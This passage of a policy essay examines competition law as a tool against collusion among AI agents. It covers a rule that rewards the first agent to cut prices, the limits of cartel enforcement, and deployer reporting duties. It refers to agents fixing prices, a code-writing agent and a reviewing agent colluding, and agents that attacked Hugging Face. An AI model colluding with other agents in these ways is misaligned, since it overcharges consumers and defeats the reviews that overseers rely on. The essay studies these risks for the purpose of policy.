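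Agents might also be able to break up their own collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule proposed by Banerjee that protects the first seller to cut its price. Suppose Alder's agent cuts its price from £32 to £28, and Birch's agent punishes it by dropping to £23. The authority would then top up Alder's revenue to offset the punishment. The prospect of this top-up gives each agent an incentive to cut first, so prices should fall without the authority having to pay anything.

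The scheme does not require an agent to understand that it has been colluding, which is an advantage over asking it to confess. But the authority must distinguish punishment from an ordinary competitive response, and agents might take turns colluding and claiming the reward. The scheme also has no obvious application to the code writer and reviewer, because neither would gain by defecting.

### A first foothold or a distraction

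Competition law is an attractive starting point because it already exists, so authorities don't have to wait for agreement on how to regulate AI in general. They have investigators, data scientists, powers to demand evidence and some experience with software that coordinates rivals. Companies also take the risk seriously enough for their lawyers to discuss it. Linklaters' *Agentic AI* lists "agentic collusion" first among the antitrust risks from AI agents.

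Markets are also a good place to learn how to deal with collusion among AI agents, because an authority can estimate a competitive price, check whether agents charge more, and test whether an intervention lowers prices. Few other settings offer such a clear measure of unwanted cooperation. Methods developed in markets for preserving logs, testing agents together and checking an operator's compliance could later be useful in settings where failure would do more harm than overcharging consumers.

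Yet an authority looking for cartels may miss other kinds of collusion among AI agents. It will ask whether the agents belong to rivals and whether customers paid too much, and close the case if either answer is no. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, both answers would be no. Legislators might also conclude that stronger pricing rules are enough to deal with AI collusion, although the most dangerous forms could involve only one company's agents and no customers.

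Legal doctrine on algorithmic collusion is unsettled even within competition law, and PYMNTS's *Agentic AI, Markets and Competition Law* (2026) describes it as still at an early stage. Enforcement is also slow. More than three and a half years passed between the first major news report about RealPage's software and a judge's approval of the government's settlement with the company. AI developers may replace a model several times in that period, and an attack by hundreds of agents can be over in days.

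Competition rules could make some safety work harder. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to test their agents together, because the agents will interact in the real world, but that concerns about commercially sensitive information could hinder this. Developers are competitors, and their lawyers may worry that an antitrust authority would object to such cooperation. Governments could help by hosting the tests and stating which results the developers may share.

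The case for using competition law is strong where rivals' agents share confidential data or make deals, because authorities already have the power to act. It is much weaker for shared foundation models, where the evidence supports testing the models before deployment. For agents that work for one deployer, legislators would need to start by requiring the deployer to prevent, record and report harmful coordination, whether or not competitors are involved.
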